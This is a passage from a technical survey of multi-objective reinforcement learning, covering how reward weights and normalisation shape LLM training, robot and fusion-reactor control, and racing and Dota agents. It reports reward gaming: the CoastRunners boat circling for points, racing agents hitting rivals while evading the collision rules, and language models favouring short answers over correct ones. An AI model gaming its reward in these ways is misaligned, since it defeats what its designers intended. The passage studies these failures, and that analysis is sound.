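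Changing the weights had little effect. The models first learned to write short answers, because that was easier than being correct. In a larger model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, although overlong answers also rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Restricting the reward in this way changes the utility function, because brevity no longer makes up for a wrong answer.

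Other methods protect the main reward at a later point. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) lets a secondary reward adjust the main advantage without reversing its sign. *ORPG* (2026) calculates a separate clipped objective and gradient for each reward, then reconciles the gradients.

### How GDPO changes the weights

GDPO normalises each reward separately, giving each an effective weight of $w_k/\sigma_k$. Suppose one of four answers is correct but too long, two are short but wrong, and one is neither correct nor short. With equal weights, the first three have the same total reward, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. Before its final batch step, GDPO gives 0.63 to the correct answer and 0.37 to each short one. The correct answer gets more because fewer answers are correct than short, which makes $\sigma_k$ smaller for correctness. *BalCapRL*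 (2026), which trains models to caption images, presents such distinctions as a benefit because they preserve more detail.

In this example, the extra weight on correctness is probably welcome. But a reward that almost every answer earns also has a small standard deviation, so in a group of 16 answers, a formatting reward that 15 earn gets about twice the effective weight of a correctness reward that 8 earn.

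Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) found a much worse result for GDPO in *DVAO*. In their mathematics experiments, GDPO reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 25.8% to 13.4%, although almost all the model's answers met the length limit. Normalising the rewards separately without the final batch step gave 38.8%, and adding the rewards before normalising them gave 39.0%. Liu and colleagues had found that the batch step made training more stable, so it's unclear why GDPO failed here.

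DVAO multiplies each normalised reward by its standard deviation, which cancels the earlier division:

$$A = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_k - \bar r_k)}{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k}$$

The relative weights therefore stay as the designer set them, as in GRPO, and only the size of the update changes. When two rewards vary in opposite directions, their total varies little, and GRPO magnifies the small differences that remain. DVAO avoids this. It reached 42.2% accuracy, with 99.9% of answers within the limit.

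### Correlated rewards

Rewards often overlap. A program has to compile before it can run, and it has to run before it can pass any tests. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, show that the variance of GRPO's total is the sum of all the covariances between rewards, so a reward with a wide numerical range can dominate it. In their example with three rewards, one accounts for 91% of the variance. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which don't depend on units, and leaves the numerator unchanged:

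$$A = \frac{\sum_k (r_k - \bar r_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_l \rho_{kl}}}$$

Here $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ and $l$, and the rewards already include their weights. The numerator still depends on units, so anyone who switches a reward from metres to centimetres must adjust its weight.

Hu and colleagues used seven rewards to train models of four sizes to write code. At every size, the average share of problems solved was 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points higher with CorrGRPO than with GDPO. CorrGRPO and DVAO both give totals of 0 and 1 the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, so neither separates the two cases in GDPO's example. Each still did better than GDPO in its own paper's tests, so separating those cases may matter less than expected from GDPO's rationale.

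*Whitening* treats overlap more directly by making the normalised rewards uncorrelated before the algorithm adds them up. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it because adding overlapping rewards can count the same difference between answers twice. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses whitening but proves that it can make an effective weight negative. For example, suppose a designer puts a weight of 0.9 on passing tests and 0.1 on running without errors, and the two rewards have a correlation of 0.8. After whitening, the effective weights on the normalised rewards are about 1.27 and −0.52, so for a given test result, the model earns more if its program crashes.

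### Rewards the model has mastered

Models learn some rewards faster than others. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, point out that once a model has mastered a reward, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and normalising each reward separately magnifies this noise. In one example, differences of 0.05 in a mastered reward grow to 1.41, compared with 1.73 for the useful signal from another reward. SAW weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean, so mastered rewards count less. Adding SAW to GDPO raised tool-calling accuracy only slightly, from 33.8% to 34.0% for one model and from 35.6% to 36.6% for a larger one.

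Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure progress directly. If $s_k$ is the average reward as a fraction of its possible range, their method, SA-MRPO, changes the weight to

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is now a setting that controls the strength of the adjustment, not the discount factor. If formatting is at 95% and correctness at 40%, equal weights with $\gamma = 1$ become 0.05 and 0.6 times their original size. An answer with normalised rewards of 1.5 for formatting and −0.5 for correctness has a positive advantage under GDPO. SA-MRPO makes it negative for any $\gamma$ above about 0.44.

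SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics, with one training run per setting. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the method stops the model from losing a skill it has mastered. They also note that a reward far below its maximum may have little room for improvement. If most questions are too hard for the model, for example, correctness keeps a high weight even though the model can't improve much.

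### The exchange rate after each fix

The methods put different values on one more point of reward $k$. The table leaves out factors that apply equally to every reward.

| Method | Effective weight |
|---|---|
| GRPO, DVAO, CorrGRPO | $w_k$ |
| GDPO | $w_k/\sigma_k$ |
| SA-MRPO | $w_k\,(1-s_k)^{\gamma}/\sigma_k$ |
| Whitening | depends on all the weights and correlations, and can be negative |

Under GDPO, $\sigma_k$ varies between questions and changes as the model learns, so training doesn't maximise any fixed weighted sum of the rewards. That may be acceptable if a developer only wants every score to rise, but one who has a real exchange rate between rewards, such as the cost of each extra token, should use a method that preserves $w_k$ and check the units.

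It is harder to say which method trains the best models. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) noted that systematic comparisons were lacking and proposed a benchmark that would cover both competing and correlated objectives and repeat training with different random seeds. The 2026 papers mostly use their own combinations of models, rewards and settings, and GDPO's opposite results in mathematics show how much those choices can matter.

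## Trade-offs in robot and plant control

Most learning controllers for robots and simulated characters maximise a weighted sum of several rewards. *AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025) describes designers choosing the weights by trial and error and retraining after every change. The alternative is to train for many sets of weights at once and choose among them afterwards. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how sharply the rewards conflict and how much extra training it requires.

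### One running reward, term by term

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner with six motors. Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues (2026), in *Momba*, give its two rewards at each step as

$$r_{\text{speed}} = \min(v, 4) + 1, \qquad r_{\text{energy}} = 4 - \sum_i a_i^2 + 1.$$

Here $v$ is the forward speed and $a_i$ is the effort of motor $i$. Speeds above 4 add no further reward. Effort is squared, so driving a motor twice as hard quadruples its penalty. The final 1 is a bonus for keeping going, and because it appears in both rewards, it counts in full whatever the weights.

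Suppose running at a speed of 4 takes a total squared effort of 3. Running then earns (5, 2) per step, and staying still earns (1, 5). If $w$ is the weight on speed, running scores $2 + 3w$ and staying still scores $5 - 4w$, so the cheetah should run only when $w$ is above 3/7.

The same weights set a different trade-off between speed and effort on another robot. The simulated humanoid's rewards multiply speed by 1.25 and squared effort by 4, so with equal weights, one unit of squared effort cancels 3.2 units of speed, compared with one unit on HalfCheetah.

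Following a planned movement closely also often conflicts with moving smoothly. AMOR, a controller from Disney Research, trains simulated humanoids and a two-legged robot to copy recorded human movements. It has seven objectives, one of which combines four penalties for rough movement. The table shows the fixed scale on each penalty, before the user applies any weights.

| Objective | Squared quantity | Humanoid | Robot |
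|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-body, lower-body and foot joints (three objectives) | error in joint angles | 1 | 7 |
| Hands and feet | errors in position, orientation and velocity | 1 | 1 |
| Trunk | error in orientation | 1 | 1 |
| Velocity | errors in the trunk's movement and rotation | 1 | 2 |
| Smoothness | torque | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| | change in action since the last step | 0.00001 | 1.5 |
| | change in that change | 0.00001 | 0.45 |
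| | joint acceleration | 0.000001 | 0.0000025 |

Suppose one of the robot's joints is off target by 0.1, and the controller can correct this only by switching an action between 0.1 and −0.1 at every step. With equal weights, the penalty for the error is 7 × 0.01 = 0.07 per step. The penalty for switching is 1.5 × 0.04 + 0.45 × 0.16 = 0.132, even without the torque and acceleration terms, so the robot should accept the error. On the humanoid, the penalty is 0.01 for the error and only 0.000002 for switching. A simulated character can shake with almost no penalty, but shaking makes a real machine noisy and wears out its parts.

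### Seven simulated tasks

*Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2020) introduced the two-objective HalfCheetah and six other tasks that researchers still use. Its algorithm, PGMORL, first trains several policies at evenly spaced weights. For each policy, it fits an S-shaped curve to past results to predict how much each objective would improve with more training at a given weight. It then trains the combinations of policy and weight that should add the most hypervolume and leave the smallest gaps in the front, and repeats the process.

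With the same number of simulation steps, PGMORL's hypervolume was 2% to 31% higher than that of separate policies trained at preselected weights. The strongest older method, MOEA/D, came within 9% of PGMORL's hypervolume on every task and slightly exceeded it on two. PGMORL had a clearer advantage in the density of its front. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, the average squared gap between neighbouring policies was about one thirtieth of MOEA/D's.

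The Walker2d front consisted of four families of policies with different gaits. Averaging the network parameters of two policies within a family worked well, with results within 1% of the intended outcome on most tasks. Averaging across families did not work, and Xu and colleagues concluded that a single continuous family of policies could not represent a front effectively. PGMORL also missed the fastest Walker2d policies. Finding them requires long training with little progress, and a curve fitted to past progress predicts no gain from continuing.

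Momba tests that conclusion because it uses one preference-conditioned network for all weights. It modifies CAPQL, Lu and colleagues' algorithm that adds entropy to the reward, mainly by changing the networks. The table gives the final results after 1 million training steps each for Momba and CAPQL and many more for PGMORL.

| Task | Objectives | PGMORL's steps (millions) | Hypervolume: CAPQL / PGMORL / Momba | Expected utility: CAPQL / PGMORL / Momba |
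|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | speed in two directions | 48 | 1.69 / 4.01 / 7.78 (× 10⁶) | 1,230 / 1,880 / 2,580 |
| HalfCheetah | speed, energy | 30 | 5.42 / 4.86 / 5.84 (× 10⁶) | 2,230 / 2,070 / 2,340 |
| Hopper | speed, height | 48 | 1.21 / 1.53 / 1.81 (× 10⁷) | 3,430 / 3,760 / 4,070 |
| Hopper | speed, height, energy | 120 | 1.68 / 2.68 / 2.95 (× 10¹⁰) | 2,530 / 2,950 / 3,120 |
| Humanoid | speed, energy | 120 | 0.65 / 2.12 / 3.96 (× 10⁷) | 2,650 / 4,540 / 5,990 |
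| Swimmer | speed, energy | 12 | 0.56 / 1.75 / 1.66 (× 10⁴) | 93 / 127 / 123 |
| Walker2d | speed, energy | 30 | 2.38 / 3.47 / 5.15 (× 10⁶) | 1,620 / 1,800 / 2,120 |

Across the seven tasks, Momba's hypervolume was about 35% higher than PGMORL's and its expected utility 16% higher. These figures may overstate Momba's advantage. Štafa and colleagues reran PGMORL with its original code and settings, but got a lower hypervolume than Xu and colleagues had reported on all seven tasks, including 21.2 million instead of 46.4 million on the humanoid. Momba's hypervolume is also below Xu and colleagues' 2020 figures on four tasks. The versions of the simulated tasks differ, so the two sets of numbers aren't strictly comparable. The evidence that Momba needs less experience is stronger, since it used between a twelfth and a 120th of PGMORL's steps.

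Scores on HalfCheetah have little room left to improve. Each reward is at most 5 per step, or 2,500 over a 500-step episode, so the hypervolume can't exceed 2,500 × 2,500 = 6.25 million. Momba reached 93% of that limit, even though reaching all of it would require running at full speed without effort. The humanoid task is harder. A humanoid that stood still without effort would earn 1,500 for speed and 3,000 for energy, a hypervolume of 4.5 million. CAPQL scored only 6.5 million because its policies mostly saved energy and barely moved forward.

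### What produced the gains

Momba has about ten times as many parameters as CAPQL, but size alone doesn't explain its results, since enlarging a plain network trained in the usual way brought little improvement. The largest gain came from Momba's critic, which assigns probabilities to 101 levels of the weighted return instead of estimating a single average. This keeps the size of the updates stable. A plain network with this critic did at least as well as the modern network without it. Normalising the network's inputs, internal features and parameters helped further, with input normalisation accounting for just over half of that improvement.

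The 101 levels cover a fixed range, so Momba divides each reward by the highest return seen so far on that objective. This changes the exchange rate between objectives, as normalisation did in GDPO. If the highest returns are 5,000 for speed and 2,500 for energy, equal weights make a unit of energy worth two units of speed. Neither measure in the table would show this, because both are calculated as if each user gets the best policy in the set.

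In *COLA*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute slow learning instead to existing methods relearning the same skills for each set of weights. COLA shares one internal representation of what the agent needs to know across all weights. It also adds a training term that limits the errors conflicting preferences cause in the value estimates. They report large improvements over earlier methods on continuous control tasks. Štafa and colleagues did not include COLA in their comparison, so it is unclear which approach works better or whether combining them would work better still.

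Work on separate policies also continues. *Multi-Policy Pareto Front Tracking Based Online and Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports higher hypervolume than competing methods on seven robot tasks, with far fewer environment steps.

### The cost of more objectives

Six of the seven tasks in the table have only two objectives. Hopper is the only robot with both a two-objective and a three-objective version, and PGMORL used 48 million steps for the first and 120 million for the second. Momba used 1 million for each, but a fixed budget leaves less training for each trade-off as objectives are added.

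Momba and AMOR both draw weights at random, giving every combination that sums to 1 the same chance. With $m$ objectives, the probability that a particular objective gets a weight above $x$ is

$$P(w_i > x) = (1-x)^{m-1}.$$

If training weights are drawn uniformly from all combinations that sum to one, the chance that a given objective gets a weight above 0.5 is 50% with two objectives, 25% with three and 1.6% with seven. The chance of a weight above 0.9 falls from 10% with two objectives to one in a million with seven. The network therefore gets very little training for a user who cares almost entirely about one of seven objectives.

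Dominance also eliminates fewer policies as the number of objectives grows. If two policies' scores were unrelated, the chance that one dominated the other would be 1 in 2 with two objectives, but only 1 in 64 with seven. When Alegre and colleagues evaluated AMOR at 8,192 random weight settings, no policy dominated any other. That is too many policies to choose from a list, so the user has to search them by adjusting the weights and watching the result.

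The difficulty of multi-objective learning depends on how much the objectives conflict as well as how many there are. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, it approaches that of ordinary reinforcement learning when the objectives largely agree. AMOR may benefit from this, since six of its seven objectives reward following the same recorded movement. These six still conflict to some extent, because the robot can rarely physically reproduce a recorded human movement exactly. Tracking the upper body can interfere with tracking the lower body.

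### A clutch and a fusion reactor

The wet clutch in the earlier example connects two shafts by pressing plates together in oil. In *Improving wet clutch engagement with reinforcement learning*, Van Vaerenbergh, Rodríguez and colleagues (2012) learned a control signal on an approximate model and then improved it on a real clutch. They changed the reward for the second stage, where they could measure the actual loss of torque.

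In *On the Behaviour of Scalarization Methods for the Engagement of a Wet Clutch* (2013), Brys, Van Moffaert and colleagues tried several utility functions instead, compared the front each could reach, and used a simple search to explore the functions' settings. Hayes and colleagues point out that some of the resulting policies beat those from 2012. However, trying more rewards gives more chances to find a good policy, so a fairer test would give an engineer using a single reward the same number of training runs.

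A tokamak is a ring-shaped device that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a network to set the voltages of all 19 control coils on a Swiss research tokamak 10,000 times a second. The network had to keep the plasma's current, position and shape on target while keeping the coils within their limits.

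To combine these goals into one reward, Degrave and colleagues converted the error on each objective into a quality between 0 and 1. They then combined the qualities with a geometric mean or a smooth function that emphasises the worst, rather than an ordinary weighted sum. If the current has a quality of 0.9 and the shape 0.4, with equal weights, their geometric mean is 0.6. Raising the shape to 0.5 adds 0.07, while raising the current to 1 adds 0.03. An ordinary average would rise by 0.05 in both cases.

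This utility is calculated at each step, so a standard algorithm can maximise the total. High utility at some steps could offset low utility at others, but crossing an operating limit brings a large penalty and ends the episode, which rules out the worst of these trade-offs.

The network ran on the real machine without further training. In a test lasting about a second, its typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the current and 0.75 centimetres in the shape, well within the targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. Other controllers produced harder shapes, and one held two separate plasmas for a fifth of a second.

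The controller's behavior still depended on the choice of objectives. With rewards for only the plasma's position and current, the controller made the plasma rounder, which removed a vertical instability. A physicist who wanted an elongated plasma would have had to add an objective for elongation. Degrave and colleagues also found that the power supplies could stick when a coil's current changed direction, so they added a penalty for currents near zero. Each such change requires training a new policy, which generally took one to three days with 5,000 simulators running in parallel.

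### Changing the weights on a running robot

AMOR avoids retraining by taking the weights as an input. Its training algorithm, a version of PPO, keeps a separate value estimate for each objective and draws new weights for every episode. Training took about five days on one graphics processor, which ran 8,192 simulations at once.

On the real robot, a dance with equal reward weights produced much more joint vibration than in simulation, and raising the weight on smoothness reduced it. A double pirouette was harder because no fixed weights worked for the whole movement. The robot needed a high weight on velocity at the start to build enough spin, then a higher weight on smoothness to come out of the turn. Finding this schedule took about a day of experiments. Alegre and colleagues report that their earlier fixed-weight controller could not do the pirouette.

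The AMOR paper argues that repeated retraining would have been infeasible at five days a run. This overstates the saving, because an agent trained on fixed weights converges faster than AMOR. That agent also earned a somewhat higher total reward at those weights. The saving could still be large. If a fixed-weight run took two and a half days, AMOR's six days of training and tuning would be quicker for anyone who needed three or more runs.

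They also trained a second network to choose the weights from moment to moment, rewarding it for movements that a classifier could not distinguish from the recordings. In simulation, the average joint error was 9.55 degrees with this network and 10.02 degrees with equal weights. Equal weights are a weak baseline, so the gain over a good set of hand-tuned weights might be smaller.

### Giving a robot instructions in words

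Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and written instructions, and usually learn by imitating demonstrations. *MO-VLA* (Yang, Wu and Jing, 2026) also uses the instruction to set the trade-off. A language model splits "open the drawer carefully" into the task and a pair of weights, such as 0.3 for efficiency and 0.7 for safety. Efficiency means finishing quickly. Safety here means using little energy and moving smoothly, so it doesn't directly cover collisions or injuries.

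The weights scale and shift the internal features of the part of the network that produces actions. At first the scaling is close to 1 and the shift close to 0, so the robot behaves as it did after imitation. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the behaviour over 300,000 steps, with a gradually weakening penalty for departing from the imitated policy.

In a simulated drawer-opening task, the robot's behaviour shifted gradually from efficient to safe as the instruction changed from "rapidly" to "precisely". At the two extremes, it performed nearly as well as models trained for one objective alone. Across eight tasks, it succeeded 90% of the time on average, compared with 64% for imitation alone and 88% for a model fine-tuned on a single reward for completing the task.

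The two-point difference is too small to show that multiple objectives improve success, especially as the two models used different learning algorithms. It is better evidence that adjustable behaviour need not reduce success. It is also uncertain whether scaling and shifting features helps, because when Yang, Wu and Jing removed this mechanism, they had to discard the pretrained action network too, and either change could explain the worse results. All the tests were in simulation.

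### When one tuned reward is enough

The tokamak results strongly support using a single reward when the target is known and the simulator is accurate. The user then needs only one policy, so training at other weights would be wasted. Hypervolume is the wrong measure in this case because it also counts policies that nobody will run. Methods that only change how training combines the rewards have brought modest gains in this area, with a median of 1% for GCR-PPO on standard robot tasks.

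Preference-conditioned control is most useful when the right weights depend on something the designer can't simulate. In AMOR's dance, for example, the vibration was much worse on the real robot than in simulation. The pirouette is another example, because its weights had to change during the movement and the researchers found them by experimenting on the robot. Preference-conditioned control is also useful for a user who expects to give different instructions on different days.

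PGMORL, Momba, AMOR and MO-VLA all use weighted sums, and making the weights adjustable doesn't remove the limits of that method. Momba left gaps in the fronts for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and Štafa and colleagues suspect that the weighted sum is the cause. Alegre and colleagues, however, say that fronts in robot control typically have no inward bends, in which case using a weighted sum would be harmless. The tokamak's single nonlinear reward avoids the problem but gives its operators no way to change the trade-off after training.

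The fairest comparison with ordinary training is still Xu and colleagues' test against separate weighted-sum policies, because it used equal numbers of steps and the same basic learning algorithm. However, it measured the quality of the whole front. An engineer choosing between the two approaches needs to know which gives the better final controller when both have the same total time for training and tuning, including time on the real machine, and none of these studies tested that.

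## Trade-offs in game-playing agents

Computer games already calculate a score, which makes it an obvious choice of reward, though it can leave out part of what players regard as the point of the game.

### The boat that never finished

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on those points. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more than human players on average.

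Separate objectives for score and finishing might not have prevented this. Suppose a normal race is worth (100, 1), meaning 100 points and a finish, and circling until time runs out is worth (120, 0). Neither outcome dominates the other. A weighted sum favours the race if finishing is worth more than 20 points. If the episode is long enough for circling to earn 1,000 points, finishing has to be worth more than 900. Giving finishing strict priority removes the need to choose a weight, but the agent could then circle for most of the episode and finish at the last moment, for (115, 1). Preventing this requires a third objective, for time.

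Designers who had thought of all this could also have dropped the points and rewarded a fast finish. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score reflected the goal of finishing, so listing more objectives would have helped only if it had made them question that assumption. A separate count of finishes would at least have revealed the failure without anyone having to watch the boat.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's circling to a shaping reward that was not *potential-based*. A potential-based reward assigns a number to every state and gives the agent the change in that number at each step. Without discounting, the boat would have earned nothing overall from such a reward by returning to its starting point, but the actual reward gave it more points for each circuit of the lagoon.

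A safe substitute for the real goal is generally hard to find. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises the return on one while lowering it on the other. When all stochastic policies are allowed, two rewards that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant. Rewards for points and for finishing must therefore conflict for some pair of policies, although training may never encounter such a pair.

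### Racing fast and racing fairly

Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy) is Sony AI's agent for the Gran Turismo car-racing games. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) trained it on a hand-tuned weighted sum of up to eight reward terms, with different weights for each of three tracks. In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing*, Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) trained a later agent on a similar reward with one set of weights. The table lists the 2022 terms and the 2025 weights for their closest equivalents.

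| Term in 2022 | What it measures | Weight in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Course progress | metres gained along the track | 1 |
| Passing bonus | metres gained on each nearby car | 3 |
| Off-course penalty | time off the track, multiplied by speed or squared speed | 10 |
| Wall penalty | time touching a wall, multiplied by squared speed | 20 |
| Any-collision penalty | contact with another car | 6 |
| Rear-end penalty | squared difference in speed when hitting a car from behind | 0.5 |
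| Tyre-slip penalty | tyres sliding away from the direction they point | none |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | contact that the agent probably caused | none |

The 2025 agent bases its wall penalty on unsquared speed. It applies the squared-speed penalty to any collision between cars and adds two penalties for jerky steering, weighted 0.5 and 5.

Suppose the 2025 agent measures distance in metres and speed in metres per second. Each metre it gains on a nearby rival adds 1 + 3 = 4 to its reward. Touching that rival for one step, a tenth of a second, at a speed difference of 2 metres per second incurs a penalty of 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8. A bump therefore increases the total reward if it gains the agent more than two metres. With two rivals nearby, each metre adds 7, so a gain of just over one metre is enough.

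Wurman and colleagues added the passing bonus because an agent rewarded only for progress learned to follow a fast opponent instead of risking a collision. The bonus becomes a penalty when a rival gains ground, so the agent can't accumulate reward in a loop like the boat's by repeatedly letting a car past and overtaking it.

Fairness was harder to reward because human referees, called stewards, judge each collision in context, while the agent receives only a signal of contact. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes an agent trained with very large penalties for every collision. It pulled off the road, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone. When the designers penalised only collisions that seemed to be the agent's fault, agents found ways to hit rivals without triggering the rules. A week before the first public race, test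 drivers warned that such agents would be thrown out for poor sportsmanship.

The solution was a small penalty for any collision, plus larger ones for clearly bad driving. The small penalty closed the loopholes, and the larger ones did not make the agent avoid all traffic. A team of four GT Sophy cars lost to four top players by 86 points to 70 in July 2021, then won by 104 to 52 in October after further changes to the rewards, network and training. The balance was still imperfect, as the GT Sophy cars received two penalties for excessive contact in the last October race and the human drivers received one.

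### The same reward with different opponents

Racing agents trained with the same reward can also learn different trade-offs, depending on their opponents. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions when they later raced GT Sophy. Agents that trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and became less competitive. The reward weights set the penalty for a collision, but how often driving close to another car leads to one depends partly on the opponents.

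Wurman and colleagues trained the agent on a single combined reward, but successive versions still differed in speed and safety late in training. To choose the final policy, they compared thousands of saved policies on lap time, collisions and leaving the track, and kept those on the Pareto front. They then narrowed these down with skill tests, races between policies, a human committee and test drivers.

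At Sarthe, the fastest track, the agent used one policy for the crowded start and a slightly more competitive one after 2,100 metres. Switching policies during an episode is a simple way to adjust the trade-off as conditions change. The switch may not have mattered much here, since a friendly rematch using only the starting policy gave similar results.

GT Sophy was weaker at strategy. It often passed at the first opportunity on a straight, leaving its rival enough room to pass it back. Discounting may partly explain this. With $\gamma = 0.9896$ and ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 35% of its value.

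### OpenAI Five and team spirit

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions that year. Its designers cared only about winning, but games are so long that it is hard to tell which actions led to the result. They therefore added rewards for events that experienced players consider good. The table lists some of them.

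| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | one hero |
| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | one hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | one hero |
| Dying | −1 | one hero |

These reward weights are poor evidence of what the designers valued. For example, destroying a barracks earns more than winning the game, and killing an enemy has a negative reward. The negative reward corrects for overlap, because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which are rewarded separately.

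Each hero's reward is reduced by the average reward of the enemy heroes, so anything that helps one team hurts the other. All rewards except the one for winning also shrink by 40% every ten minutes of play, because heroes grow stronger and would otherwise earn most of their reward late in the game. After 30 minutes, a barracks is worth about 1.3, while winning is still worth 5.

A setting called *team spirit*, $\tau$, controls how much the heroes share. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

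$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho.$$

Suppose one hero earns 10 and its four teammates earn nothing. With $\tau = 0.3$, that hero receives 7.6 and each teammate 0.6. With $\tau = 1$, all five receive 2. The team's total is always 10, but a higher $\tau$ gives each hero more reason to help the others.

The designers ultimately wanted a team spirit of $\tau = 1$, since the heroes win or lose together. They started at 0.3 because heroes learn basic skills more easily when their rewards depend mainly on their own actions. The main training run eventually reached 1, while a second run matched its skill with $\tau$ at 0.8. The designers changed this weight to make learning easier, not because their preferences had changed.

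In a smaller experiment, an agent trained only on winning and losing reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written program and 254 for the version that beat the champions. Adding rewards beyond winning and losing made learning much faster, but the experiment was too small to show whether an agent could reach champion level without them.

### Racing agents since 2025

Lee and colleagues kept the weighted sum but changed the agent's inputs. GT Sophy received exact positions for the track and other cars. The newer agent drives using a small camera image and the car's own sensors, although its critic still uses the exact positions during training. The agent consistently beat 19 built-in opponents on three tracks after starting in last place.

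In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write and later revise several reward functions, each a weighted sum, as in the automated systems described earlier. The system discards functions that fit poorly with earlier judgments about which of two stretches of driving was better. For example, a function that agrees with 80 of 100 judgments scores (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6. The system trains agents only on the highest-scoring functions, and a second model compares these agents in pairs using video and driving data. A person then comments on the best agent, and the process repeats.

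The resulting agents were competitive with GT Sophy, and the system produced novel driving behaviours from text. The tests covered one car on one track, and one of the researchers supplied the human feedback. The method saves much of the work of tuning weights, but each trained agent still has a fixed trade-off.

Another approach changes the trade-off after training. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes Residual-MPPI, which adds a planner to adjust a trained GT Sophy policy's actions as it drives. With data from as few as 100 laps, the method can make the agent drive more conservatively or stay on the course more reliably. A comparison method that uses further reinforcement learning needed 80,000 laps.

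### Different styles of play

A game studio may prefer several opponents with recognisably different styles to the single strongest one. In *Generating Behavior-Diverse Game AIs with Evolutionary Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2020) combined deep reinforcement learning with an evolutionary search over several objectives. They reported more varied behaviour than existing methods produced, both in Atari games and in a commercial game.

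Such styles arose in the GT Sophy experiments, where weaker collision penalties produced aggressive drivers and very large ones produced timid drivers. A studio could keep some of these drivers as opponents, or train one preference-conditioned agent and let players adjust the weights. The second option needs testing for each objective, since the conditioned agent in the earlier comparison responded well to its weights in Tetris but poorly in Snake.

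Weighted sums may also miss a moderate style if it lies in an inward bend of the front, as policy C does for the courier. The weights can only vary behaviour that the objectives measure. If the objectives cover only speed and collisions, no choice of weights will reliably produce a driver that tends to overtake on the outside.

Commercial versions of GT Sophy are also no longer designed only to win. Sony AI describes version 2.1, released in March 2025, as balancing sportsmanship, finesse and temperament to make races enjoyable for players of all levels.

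### When no equilibrium exists

In all these games, the designers reduced each agent's objectives to one number. If the players instead have vector payoffs and nonlinear utility functions, there may be no *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Every game with single-number payoffs and finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided the players may choose at random.

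Under ESR, an equilibrium is still guaranteed. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (2021) explains that applying each player's utility function to every possible payoff vector turns the game into an ordinary one. Under SER, there may be no equilibrium. *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (2020), by Rădulescu and colleagues, shows this with a game in which two players each choose L, M or R and both receive the same vector.

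| Player 1's choice | Player 2: L | Player 2: M | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| M | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| R | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

Player 1's utility is the sum of the squares of the two entries, which rewards imbalance. Player 2's utility is their product, which rewards balance. If L counts as 0, M as 1 and R as 2, and $m$ is the average sum of the two choices, the average payoff is $(4-m,\, m)$. The utilities under SER are

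$$u_1 = (4-m)^2 + m^2, \qquad u_2 = m(4-m).$$

Player 2's utility is highest at $m = 2$, where player 1's is lowest. Player 2 can bring $m$ to exactly 2 whatever player 1 does, but player 1 can respond to any strategy of player 2 by always choosing L or always choosing R, which moves $m$ at least 1 away from 2. One of them therefore always has a reason to change strategy, so the game has no equilibrium.

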